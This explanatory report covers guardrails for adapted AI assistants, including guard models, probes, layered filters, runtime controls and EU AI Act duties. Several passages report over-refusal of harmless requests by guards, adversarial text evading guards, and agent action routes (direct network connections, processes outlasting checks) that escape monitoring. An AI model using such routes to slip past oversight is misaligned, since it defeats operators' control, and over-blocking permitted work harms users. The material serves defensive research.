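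*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that probes alone are also less accurate than classifiers built on language models, so developers often send the cases a probe flags to a more accurate guard model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that this keeps most of the guard's performance while using little more computation than the probe alone. If a 1-millisecond probe sends 5% of messages to a guard that takes 500 milliseconds, the average delay is 26 milliseconds. However, harmful messages that the probe misses never reach the guard.

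| Type of check | What it needs | Time it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-category guard | A suitable model and a threshold | Milliseconds to over a second | Misses the organisation's own rules |
| Policy-reading guard | A clear written policy | Often more, because it generates reasoning | Exceptions and bans on harmless content |
| Rules in code | Exact patterns or conditions | Almost none | Unexpected wording |
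| Activation probe | Labelled examples and access to activations | Under 1 millisecond in one test | Tied to one version of one model |

### Building a guard for schools

In *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production*, Niknazar, Haley and colleagues (2024) give an early account of building a domain-specific guard for an American school platform. Their initial requirements were that the guard catch harmful content and subjects unsuitable for young children, and return a verdict along with scores for attributes such as violence and religion. For texts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, the service had to handle 50 requests a second with a typical response time of one second. Longer texts could take three seconds.

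To create the data, the team listed 100 unsafe topics, 50 controversial or irrelevant ones such as divorce, and 120 safe ones such as recycling. They assembled 23,304 queries and first labelled them by assumption. After a review found errors, they reclassified the whole set as 14,251 appropriate and 9,053 inappropriate queries. A large language model then added attribute scores to a quarter of the data, which the team used to train the guard. They later added 3,000 long passages from Wikipedia.

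Researchers fine-tuned four models as guards to flag inappropriate queries and chose Mistral 7B, which caught 72.5% of inappropriate queries and wrongly flagged 5.2% of appropriate ones. Training on longer texts raised these figures to 80.8% and 7.6%. To make the guard faster, they cut its instructions from 397 tokens to 100 and replaced the written scores with a short code. The faster version caught 74.2% of inappropriate queries and wrongly flagged 6.4% of appropriate ones.

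The percentages are consistent with a test of only 120 inappropriate and 172 appropriate queries. If so, the faster guard missed 31 inappropriate queries instead of 23, and Mistral beat the much smaller Gemma 2B by four queries. A school choosing between such models would need a larger test.

The guard also performed worse outside the classroom. On a public collection of news comments, its accuracy was 73.9%, higher than GPT-3.5's 69.6%, but it caught only half of the toxic comments. Gemini Pro caught 79.2%, with more false alarms. Niknazar and colleagues left it to future work to let each school district adjust the rules. A guard that takes a written policy as input now makes such adjustments easier, though a district would still need local examples to test them.

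### Results by domain

GuardSet-X, also called Poly-Guard, is a public dataset of more than 100,000 examples for testing guards in eight domains. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents from regulators, professional bodies and companies, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. Models with little safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule, and a further prompt produced safe examples on the same subjects.

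The researchers tested 19 guards. The table shows the recall of four of them in five domains.

| Guard | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86.0% | 74.3% | 84.4% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | 77.1% | 63.8% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 65.8% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

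A guard that works well in one domain can fail in another. Llama Guard 4 caught three quarters of the cybersecurity violations but less than a quarter of those in education. Guards generally missed harm more often than they raised false alarms. In social media, for example, average precision was 70.1% and average recall was 47.9%. Granite Guardian's 3-billion-parameter version had a higher average F1 score than its 5-billion-parameter version, so a larger guard was not always better.

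The rankings also changed when the researchers added text designed to evade the guards. On examples that all five guards in this test had originally caught, the attacks succeeded 92.8% of the time against the larger Granite Guardian and 19.8% of the time against WildGuard. A bank would therefore need results both with and without such attacks.

Language models wrote the examples in GuardSet-X, most of its policies came from Western institutions, and newer guards may do better than those tested. The dataset also provides little evidence about how rules interact. When *LPG* uses it to test policy-reading guards, a single rule determines the correct answer to each example.

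### When retrieved documents change the verdict

Many adapted applications add documents to a customer's message, which may change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, October 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models adapted as guards. It compared each guard's verdict on a query alone with its verdict when five harmless Wikipedia passages were added. The passages did not change how dangerous the query was, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

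Adding documents to the query changed the input guards' verdicts about 14% of the time on 1,569 safe queries, many of which sounded alarming. On average, a third of these changes were new false alarms, and the rest corrected earlier ones. On 6,795 harmful queries, the verdicts changed 10.9% of the time. In 72% of those changes, the guards missed harm they had caught in the query alone.

The verdicts probably change because harmless text pushes them towards "safe", which removes some false alarms but hides some real harm. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate informative writing with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complex. Length alone does not explain the changes, because one document was enough to change many verdicts and adding more made little difference.

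Output guards had the same problem. When the researchers kept the answer fixed and added the documents to the guard's input, 8.4% of verdicts changed. People examined 150 of these changes and judged 64% to be for the worse.

Two simple remedies did not solve the problem. More reasoning reduced the rate of changes by only about 0.5 percentage points for input guards and 1.5 for output guards. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse.

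A bank should therefore check the customer's message before adding documents, and give the output guard only the question and the answer. It can check retrieved text for hidden instructions separately. The bank still has to test each guard on the kind of input that guard will receive in use, because a threshold chosen for short messages may not suit longer ones. The bank's own documents could also affect verdicts differently from Wikipedia text.

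### Sources, disclosures and handover

A harm classifier will usually pass an answer that gives the wrong overdraft fee, because nothing in it looks dangerous. A grounding check compares the answer with its sources. The application can split the answer into claims and look for a passage that supports each one. Ordinary code can check a fee or an interest rate against the bank's current table.

OneShield's factuality detector uses the question and answer to search a trusted collection, then compares the answer with the most relevant passage. It was right 87.5% of the time on 2,000 test items covering facts about large companies, such as the name of a chief executive. Questions about a bank's procedures would probably be harder. This kind of check can also approve a wrong answer if the search returns an outdated document or one about a different bank card.

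Required disclosures need a different check because the fault is an omission. Code can look for fixed wording, but whether a disclosure is required often depends on the conversation. In one *SafePyramid* example, a chatbot explains how someone may use a named person's social media posts without saying that this is general information, not legal advice. The rest of the conversation also triggers a duty to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. A guard needs both the rule and the whole conversation as input to detect that omission.

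Gehrmann and colleagues note that the AILuminate safety test accepts specialised advice if it comes with a disclaimer, which may not satisfy the rules for financial firms. Those rules require investment recommendations to suit the client and have a reasonable basis, and they forbid marketing that misleads by leaving something out. If an assistant recommends a risky fund to someone who needs her savings next month, the fund is unsuitable even if the assistant adds "this is not financial advice".

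The application could instead detect the recommendation and pass it to an adviser. OneShield has a similar detector that separates health advice from other statements about health and from general text. In a public test, it caught 88.8% of the advice, and 86.6% of its flags were correct. A clinic could use such a detector to hold an answer about changing a dose until a nurse has read it, even if a harm classifier doesn't flag it. If the detector performed as it did in the test, about 11 of every 100 pieces of advice would still go straight to the patient, so the clinic may need to send questions about doses to a nurse from the start.

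Handing a flagged answer to a nurse or adviser works only if one is available. That person needs the original question, the draft answer and the reason for the flag. Outside working hours, the application should show users when someone will reply and how to get urgent help.

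## Comparing upstream, model-level and downstream guardrails

A clinic can send every question about doses to a nurse instead of the model (an upstream guardrail), train the assistant to refer such questions to a nurse (a model-level guardrail), or hold the assistant's answers until a nurse has read them (a downstream guardrail). The upstream guardrail takes more of the nurse's time, the model-level one relies on the model behaving in use as it did in tests, and the downstream one relies on a detector to pick out which answers to hold.

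### The three levels side by side

| | Upstream | Model-level | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | The message, the login and the retrieved documents | The whole input and the model's internal activations | The answer or proposed action, and records to check it against |
| Who can change it | The deployer | Whoever can train the model or reach its activations | The deployer |
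| Time to change it | Minutes for a rule, longer for a trained guard | Hours or days of training, then retesting | Minutes for a rule, longer for a trained guard |
| Cost per request | Almost none for code, an extra model call for a guard | Almost none for a trained refusal | As upstream, plus any discarded answer or human review |
| Typical failure | Blocks harmless messages that sound dangerous | Gives in to a disguised request, or weakens after fine-tuning | Misses actions that take another route |
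| Evidence for an auditor | The rule, the guard's score and the documents supplied | Test results for that version of the model | The proposed action, the decision and who approved it |

Upstream and downstream guardrails can use much of the same software, but they check different information. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes Ryt AI, a retail banking assistant in which a fine-tuned guard model screens each input before other components carry out payments. This stops abusive messages early but can't catch a mistake the assistant makes later. A downstream check can examine the answer or payment itself, but only after the bank has paid for the computation that produced it.

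A downstream check works only on actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, though its experiments tested only four of them. A gateway between the agent and its tools can read the full content of each request, but the agent's code may also open a network connection directly or start a process that keeps running after the check. By the paper's analysis, five of the 15 routes escape every control placed above the operating system. Monitoring in the operating system covers nearly all the routes but doesn't show what the messages contain. A bank should therefore give its assistant no way to move money except through the software that checks refunds and transfers.

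A deployer that rents a model can't change its weights, though it may be able to use controls that the provider runs around the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses the feasibility of 20 ways to govern models in use, including request tracing, output filtering and permission checks on agents' actions. The underlying technology for 15 of them was already in commercial production in September 2026, judging by documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

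Available mechanisms do not always give adequate protection. Ansari also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combined three levels of capability with four roles, such as user or deployer. Output filtering was adequate against two, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside the model but leave those on the provider's platform in place. A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines loses the platform's controls and has to replace them. Ansari's ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven mechanisms checked.

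Model-level controls leave the weakest evidence about individual requests. A trained refusal appears in the conversation log, but nothing records which rule caused it. Some providers show a model's written reasoning, but this may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An auditor must therefore rely mainly on test results for that version of the model. By contrast, a check in code can record the rule, the facts it used and the decision every time it runs.

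### Turning five requirements into controls

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, an early survey, observed that the difficulty in building a guardrail often lies in establishing its requirements. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a method for getting from a requirement to a control. After identifying the objective, the organisation writes each possible control in a fixed form:

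$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

For a limit on refunds, the actor *a* is the assistant, the action *x* is issuing a refund, and *r* is what the action affects, the bank's money. The condition φ is that the amount exceeds 50 pounds, and the decision δ is to pass the request to an employee. The evidence ε is a record of the approval, and the person accountable for the control, *o*, might be the head of payments.

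The organisation then judges whether software can enforce the rule while the application is running. Runtime enforcement works best when the harm is hard to undo, the relevant facts are available before the action, the rule is precise and the result is easy to log. It works poorly for rules that require social or ethical judgement. Based on this assessment, the organisation assigns the requirement to the system's design, a runtime check, a later audit or some combination, and sends ambiguous, high-impact cases to a person.

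Koch illustrates this with a company's purchasing agent. A rule that purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval becomes an approval gate. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly is too open-ended for an automatic check, so Koch handles it through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. Koch has not tested the proposed method on a working system.

Applied to the bank's assistant, it could lead to these choices:

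| Requirement | Main control | Level | Supporting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hate speech | Trained refusal | Model-level | A guard model on answers |
| No personalised investment advice | A check on the answer, with handover to an adviser | Downstream | A rule in the system prompt |
| No disclosure of another customer's data | A search limited to records the user may see | Upstream | A check on outgoing messages |
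| Equal treatment | The choice of inputs and decision method | Design, before any request | Regular comparison of outcomes between groups |
| No refund above a limit | A check in code before payment | Downstream | A refund tool that cannot exceed the limit |

Trained refusal suits hate speech because providers already train their models against it and recognising it depends on context. A customer who complains that someone abused her in a branch may have to repeat the insult, and a filter on incoming messages could then block her complaint. The guard on answers is a backup in case fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

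With investment advice, the same question can often be answered with or without breaking the rule. If a customer asks which fund suits his pension, the assistant may explain the types of fund but may not recommend one. Blocking the question would prevent a permitted answer, so the check belongs on the answer. This check requires judgement, so uncertain cases should go to an adviser.

A bank can protect other customers' data better by keeping it out of the assistant's training data and input than by filtering the output. The assistant cannot reveal a record it never received, whereas a filter would have to recognise that a remark about a hospital stay concerns someone else. If the assistant can also send messages, the bank needs a further rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks which documents, messages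 and tool results may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an external message if both untrusted text and sensitive data could have influenced it.

Equal treatment also calls for a design change, because a filter that examines one answer at a time can't detect unfairness that is visible only across many decisions. The bank should leave out inputs that act as proxies for protected attributes, consider using a conventional statistical model for the decision, and compare outcomes regularly.

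The refund limit is the easiest to enforce because the software compares two numbers, and a persuasive message makes no difference. But only part of a policy can be written as a check like this. *LEANGUARD* (2026) took three customer-service policies and turned the parts that tool checks could enforce into 45 formal rules covering 43 tools. Requirements about how an assistant explains a decision or treats an upset customer need other controls.

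### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and would answer them all without a filter. An input filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one in 12 blocked requests would be harmful.

The other 100 harmful requests reach the model, and an output filter that catches 80% of harmful answers checks the results. If the two filters' errors are independent, the share of harmful requests that escapes both is

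$$0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$$

which is 20 of the original 1,000. But the output filter would miss 200 of the 1,000 if it checked them all, and those 200 could include every request that the input filter missed. In that case all 100 would get through, and the second filter would add no protection.

If the second filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it also blocks about 9,890 more of them. Even if the two filters' errors are independent, the second blocks 124 harmless answers for each harmful one it stops, compared with 11 for the input filter. A second filter may still be worthwhile, but the bank should judge it by what it adds to the first.

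*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. A set of 174 pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Using judges from different companies helped little.

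Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Here *P* is the share that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the rules and one judge, it is about 2. A bank that already has an AI guard may therefore gain more from adding rules in code than from adding another AI guard.

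The rules still have to cover the relevant harms. They missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud systems, which they were not designed for. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced their overall miss rate by about a fifth, but caught nothing that combinations of three judges had missed. Yang's test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks. All the layers read the same proposed actions, so the results do not show how often an input filter and an output filter, which read different texts, would miss the same cases.

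### Tests of several levels on the same tasks

Few studies test all three levels on the same tasks. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers one of the closest comparisons. Its method blends the next-token probabilities of a small safety-trained model into the first few tokens of the main model's answer, then has a judge choose the safest of three continuations. It doesn't change the main model's weights but acts during generation, so it is closest to a model-level control. The table shows refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with harmless requests taken from OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal.

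| Control | Level | HarmBench refused | AdvBench refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.0% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Safety prompt | Upstream | 10.2% | 15.6% | 14.7% |
| Llama Guard on the request | Upstream | 98.2% | 99.4% | 34.5% |
| AlignBeam | Model-level | 79.6% | 94.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard on the answer | Downstream | 98.2% | 99.4% | 34.6% |

Llama Guard performed almost the same whether it checked the request or the answer, so for openly harmful requests the choice of guard may matter more than its position. AlignBeam refused fewer harmless requests but also missed more harmful ones. The main limitation is that the researchers used a base model, so the safety prompt's failure is weak evidence about how such a prompt would work in a finished assistant. In PolicyAlign's experiments, a policy in the prompt did make assistants safer.

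Chawla and colleagues also tried AlignBeam on specialised models. HarmBench refusals rose from 16.8% to 78.4% in a medical model and from 23.4% to 79.6% in a financial one. But on a collection of jailbreaks, the financial model's refusals fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. The least demanding form of the method roughly doubled the computing resources needed to generate an answer, and the version with the judge needed about five times as much as normal generation.

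Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested whether adding an output check improves on an input filter alone. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question set by the developer, to protect a small Qwen model. The plain input filter blocked any request with a harm score of at least 0.5. The tiered version blocked requests scoring 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3, and checked Qwen's answers to the rest.

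| Set-up | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter without the answer check | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Tiered filter with the answer check | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The tiered system refused fewer harmless requests than the plain filter because its blocking threshold was higher. The answer check itself increased false refusals. It stopped seven more answers to harmful requests, but also six to harmless ones, including one about choking an opponent in judo. When the researchers retuned both systems, the tiered one did slightly better on the main data but not consistently better on held-out data. A bank should try adjusting its first filter before paying for a second. The check judged only the answer, and might have done better with access to the customer's question.

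*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared putting company rules in an airline agent's prompt with two added checks on the agent's actions. One was code that examined the details of a proposed action, such as a booking change. The other was a language model that also read the conversation and told the agent what was missing. The table shows the share of 50 tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

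| Agent | Policy in prompt only | With checks in code | With the model as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code made two of the three agents worse because it blocked legitimate changes. About two thirds of the airline's requirements concerned procedure, such as whether the customer had confirmed a booking, and the code had no access to the conversation. The model needed that access too. When the researchers tested a version of the model without access to the conversation, GPT 5.4 failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. With only 50 tasks, some of the differences for individual agents could be due to chance.

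Checks in code can also have little effect when they don't address the attack. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tested groups of cooperating agents and found that fixed checks on message routing, format and permissions reduced attack success only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Guards on the individual agents reduced it to 7.8%, and adding checks on the meaning of messages reduced it to 5.1%. The case for enforcing a refund limit in code still holds, because such a rule needs only the amount.

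Early checks sometimes provide most of the benefit. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), an input guard raised a research agent's defence success rate from 32.4% to 45.1%. Adding guards at every later stage raised it to 53.7%. The agent used o4-mini, an older model, and newer models may need the input guard less.

### The model's judgement and separate filters

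The main argument for relying on the model is that judging a request can take as much understanding as answering it. The model has the whole conversation and can answer part of a question, ask for a missing fact or notice a danger that no rule mentions. A separate filter is usually smaller to save compute, so the less capable system may overrule the more capable one. Under cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no filter significantly faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that in some settings no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs. The paper concludes that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, so safety has to come partly from inside the model.

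The proof uses specially constructed models, so it does not show that filters fail on ordinary harmful requests. In the tests above, filters blocked nearly all of the direct requests but also caused more false refusals. The proof does give a reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, especially when a capable attacker can hide instructions that only the main model will decipher.

Separate filters are useful because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a message that deceives the model may also corrupt its judgement about whether to comply. A separate check can also stay in place when the bank changes models, and its owner can update it without retraining the assistant. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) draws a comparison with robots, which have outer safety controls even when their main controller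 performs well. It describes a general trade-off between how much a guardrail covers and how strong a guarantee it gives. Training influences almost everything a model does but guarantees very little, while a check on one action can be strict but covers only that action.

Software can enforce many of the bank's limits, such as a refund limit, without assessing whether a request is harmful or why someone made it. Judgement matters more when an action satisfies every written rule, as when a caller posing as the police persuaded the customer to move her savings. The model may be the only part of the system that can recognise the scam from what she says. The bank can let the model delay such a transfer or call in an employee, without letting it raise a limit or skip a check.

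## Who must test and document an adapted model

Suppose a bank in the EU buys an assistant that a software firm built on another company's model. If the bank later retrains the model or uses the assistant for a new purpose, some of the legal responsibility can pass to the bank. The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that firms build with them, so the bank has to check both sets of rules.

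### When an adapter becomes a model provider

The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, but it does not specify how much a firm must change such a model to become the provider of the result. The EU's executive addressed this in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission treats an adapter as a provider only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. The indicative test is whether the adapter used more than a third of the original training compute:

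$$\frac{C_{\text{change}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

Developers often estimate training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), as 6 × parameters × tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the threshold at about 3.8 × 10²³. If the bank updates all the weights in three passes over 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, it processes 30 million tokens and uses about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.0005% of the original compute. The bank would have to train on more than 2 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

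If a bank does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is almost 5,800 times the compute used by the bank in the example.

The Commission first considered a much stricter test. Its draft guidelines set a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. A firm would have reached it by training the same 32-billion-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens, which a large medical or legal project could do.

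When a bank uses a provider's fine-tuning service, which of them has modified the model is less clear. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor, so the provider may be the one modifying the model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the compute test does not apply to the original provider, whose own later fine-tuning always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

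An adapter that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary covering that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the adapter must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks of the new version. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

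### Computing power as a measure of change

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites Hacker and Holweg's objection that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour greatly. For example, activation steering and knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model, both use almost no compute. Ordinary fine-tuning supports the objection too, since a small training run weakened the refusals of SafeTune's clinical assistant.

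The Commission chose compute because it expects a change on this scale to alter a model significantly and to involve a large amount of new data, which matters for the copyright duties. It made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed figure would catch changes to large models sooner. The one-third test is also easy to calculate for anyone who knows the original model's training compute. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson called the related test for identifying general-purpose models fairly straightforward.

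The Commission also wanted to spare most developers these duties. It acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test now and says its approach may change.

Hacker and Holweg's objection about behaviour is sound, but lowering the threshold would do little for the bank's customers. For most models, the extra duties concern documentation and copyright, and would not require the bank to check whether its assistant still refuses to help a fraudster. The Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant to how an application behaves.

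### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

High-risk systems are those whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as high-risk. An assistant that only explains fees would not normally be high-risk.

Under the current text of the law, published in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that started using its fee assistant to decide who gets a loan would therefore become a provider without training anything.

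*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. It must be a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. It must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using the system (European Commission, *Article 43*). Under general EU product guidance, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

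This test does not depend on compute. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Schnurr suggests that future guidance should cover changes to system prompts, filters and safety thresholds as well as to weights. A bank could therefore change a credit system substantially by editing its system prompt.

Schnurr illustrates the difficult cases with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the change is probably substantial. It is harder to classify routine retraining on the past year's applications, a lower cut-off for the shortlist, or a vendor's switch to a newer underlying model. The classification depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated such changes, which gives providers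 a reason to define the assessment's scope broadly.

In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on who must test and document an adapted model. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the outcome.

When a bank takes over as provider, the original provider must still supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The bank should therefore read the original provider's terms before using an assistant for a new purpose, or it could take on the duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

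The bank also needs a written agreement with the firms that supply models and other components for its high-risk system, specifying what information and technical access they will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

### Duties and dates in December 2026

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, but other duties already apply. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the transparency rules began on 2 August. They are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI.

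| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 for systems released before August |
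| Meet the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The rules on substantial modification and transfer of responsibility take effect on the later dates, so a bank that changes its credit system today does not yet need a new conformity assessment under the Act. It must still follow banking, data protection and anti-discrimination law.

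Systems released before the high-risk rules apply will generally fall under them only after "significant changes in their designs". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases this as substantial modification, but the legal text uses different words, so a bank should not assume the two tests are identical. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

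Some deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess their effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission has asked for comments on a draft questionnaire for these assessments (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to large frontier developers, which train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Fine-tuning a small model does not make a large bank a frontier developer, even if its revenue is above that threshold. Most organizations that adapt models are therefore outside both laws.

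### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

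The maker of a triage tool for children might plan to retrain it every year on new cases from the same hospitals, and promise to release a new version only if accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point in any age group. Extending the tool to adults would be outside the plan. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current submissions in which manufacturers left out technical details reviewers need to judge a model's reliability and its changes.

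The AI Act has a narrower equivalent for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider set out in the initial conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, relies more on a firm's own staff. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator expects these banks to keep an inventory of all their models and rank them by risk. Staff who did not build a model have to validate it, and the bank has to monitor it in use. The regulator does not approve every change, but supervisors can examine how the bank reached its decisions.

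The British approach is more practical for an assistant whose prompt may change every week, but it depends on the bank's validators being independent and skilled. A bank can get the main benefit of the medical plans by setting pass marks before it trains a new version, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a poor result.

### A change record for the bank's assistant

An entry such as "fine-tuned the model in October" is not much use to a validator. As Afdideh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can mean updating every weight, updating some layers or training a separate adapter. Their survey, from August 2026, describes 48 ways of changing an existing model along six dimensions. Applied to two changes to the bank's assistant, these dimensions give the following record:

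| Dimension | Complaints adapter, version 4 | New overdraft fee |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what changed? | The weights, through a rank-16 LoRA adapter | The text that retrieval adds to the input |
| Goal: why? | To ask for missing details and pass disputes to staff | To quote the current fee |
| Data: with what? | 4,000 redacted conversations with answers corrected by staff | The approved fee table |
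| Persistence: for how long? | Until the bank replaces the adapter | Until the next fee change |
| Scope: how much of the model? | Selected matrices, with a removable adapter | None of the weights |
| Model type: what kind of model? | A large language model | A large language model |

The record also needs to include the exact model version, fingerprints of the data and adapter files, the test results, who approved the change, and which version to restore if the change fails. A list of the conversations in each training set will help with erasure requests.

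Afdideh and colleagues leave output filters and human review out of their scheme because these do not change the model or its input. The bank still has to record them, since changing a filter threshold can affect customers as much as adding a new adapter. They also stress that how a change is classified in their scheme does not determine whether it is a substantial modification. That depends on the system's purpose and the risks of the change.

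### What each firm can see

Each firm in the supply chain holds part of the evidence that an auditor would need.

| Firm | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its training data, methods and test results | The bank's rules and documents, and any use of a downloaded model |
| Adapter | The data and settings it used, and its own tests | The provider's safety examples, and later changes by the deployer |
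| Deployer | The system prompt, documents, logs and complaints | How the other firms trained the model, and the weights of a hosted model |

The AI Act closes part of this gap by requiring providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them. The documentation covers a model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, so a bank that downloads an open model may have the weights but little information about how the provider trained it.

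Even complete documentation for every component would not show how the components work together. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate this with an invented workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The model then responds as if to a crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. An audit of the model alone would find that it responded reasonably to the information it received.

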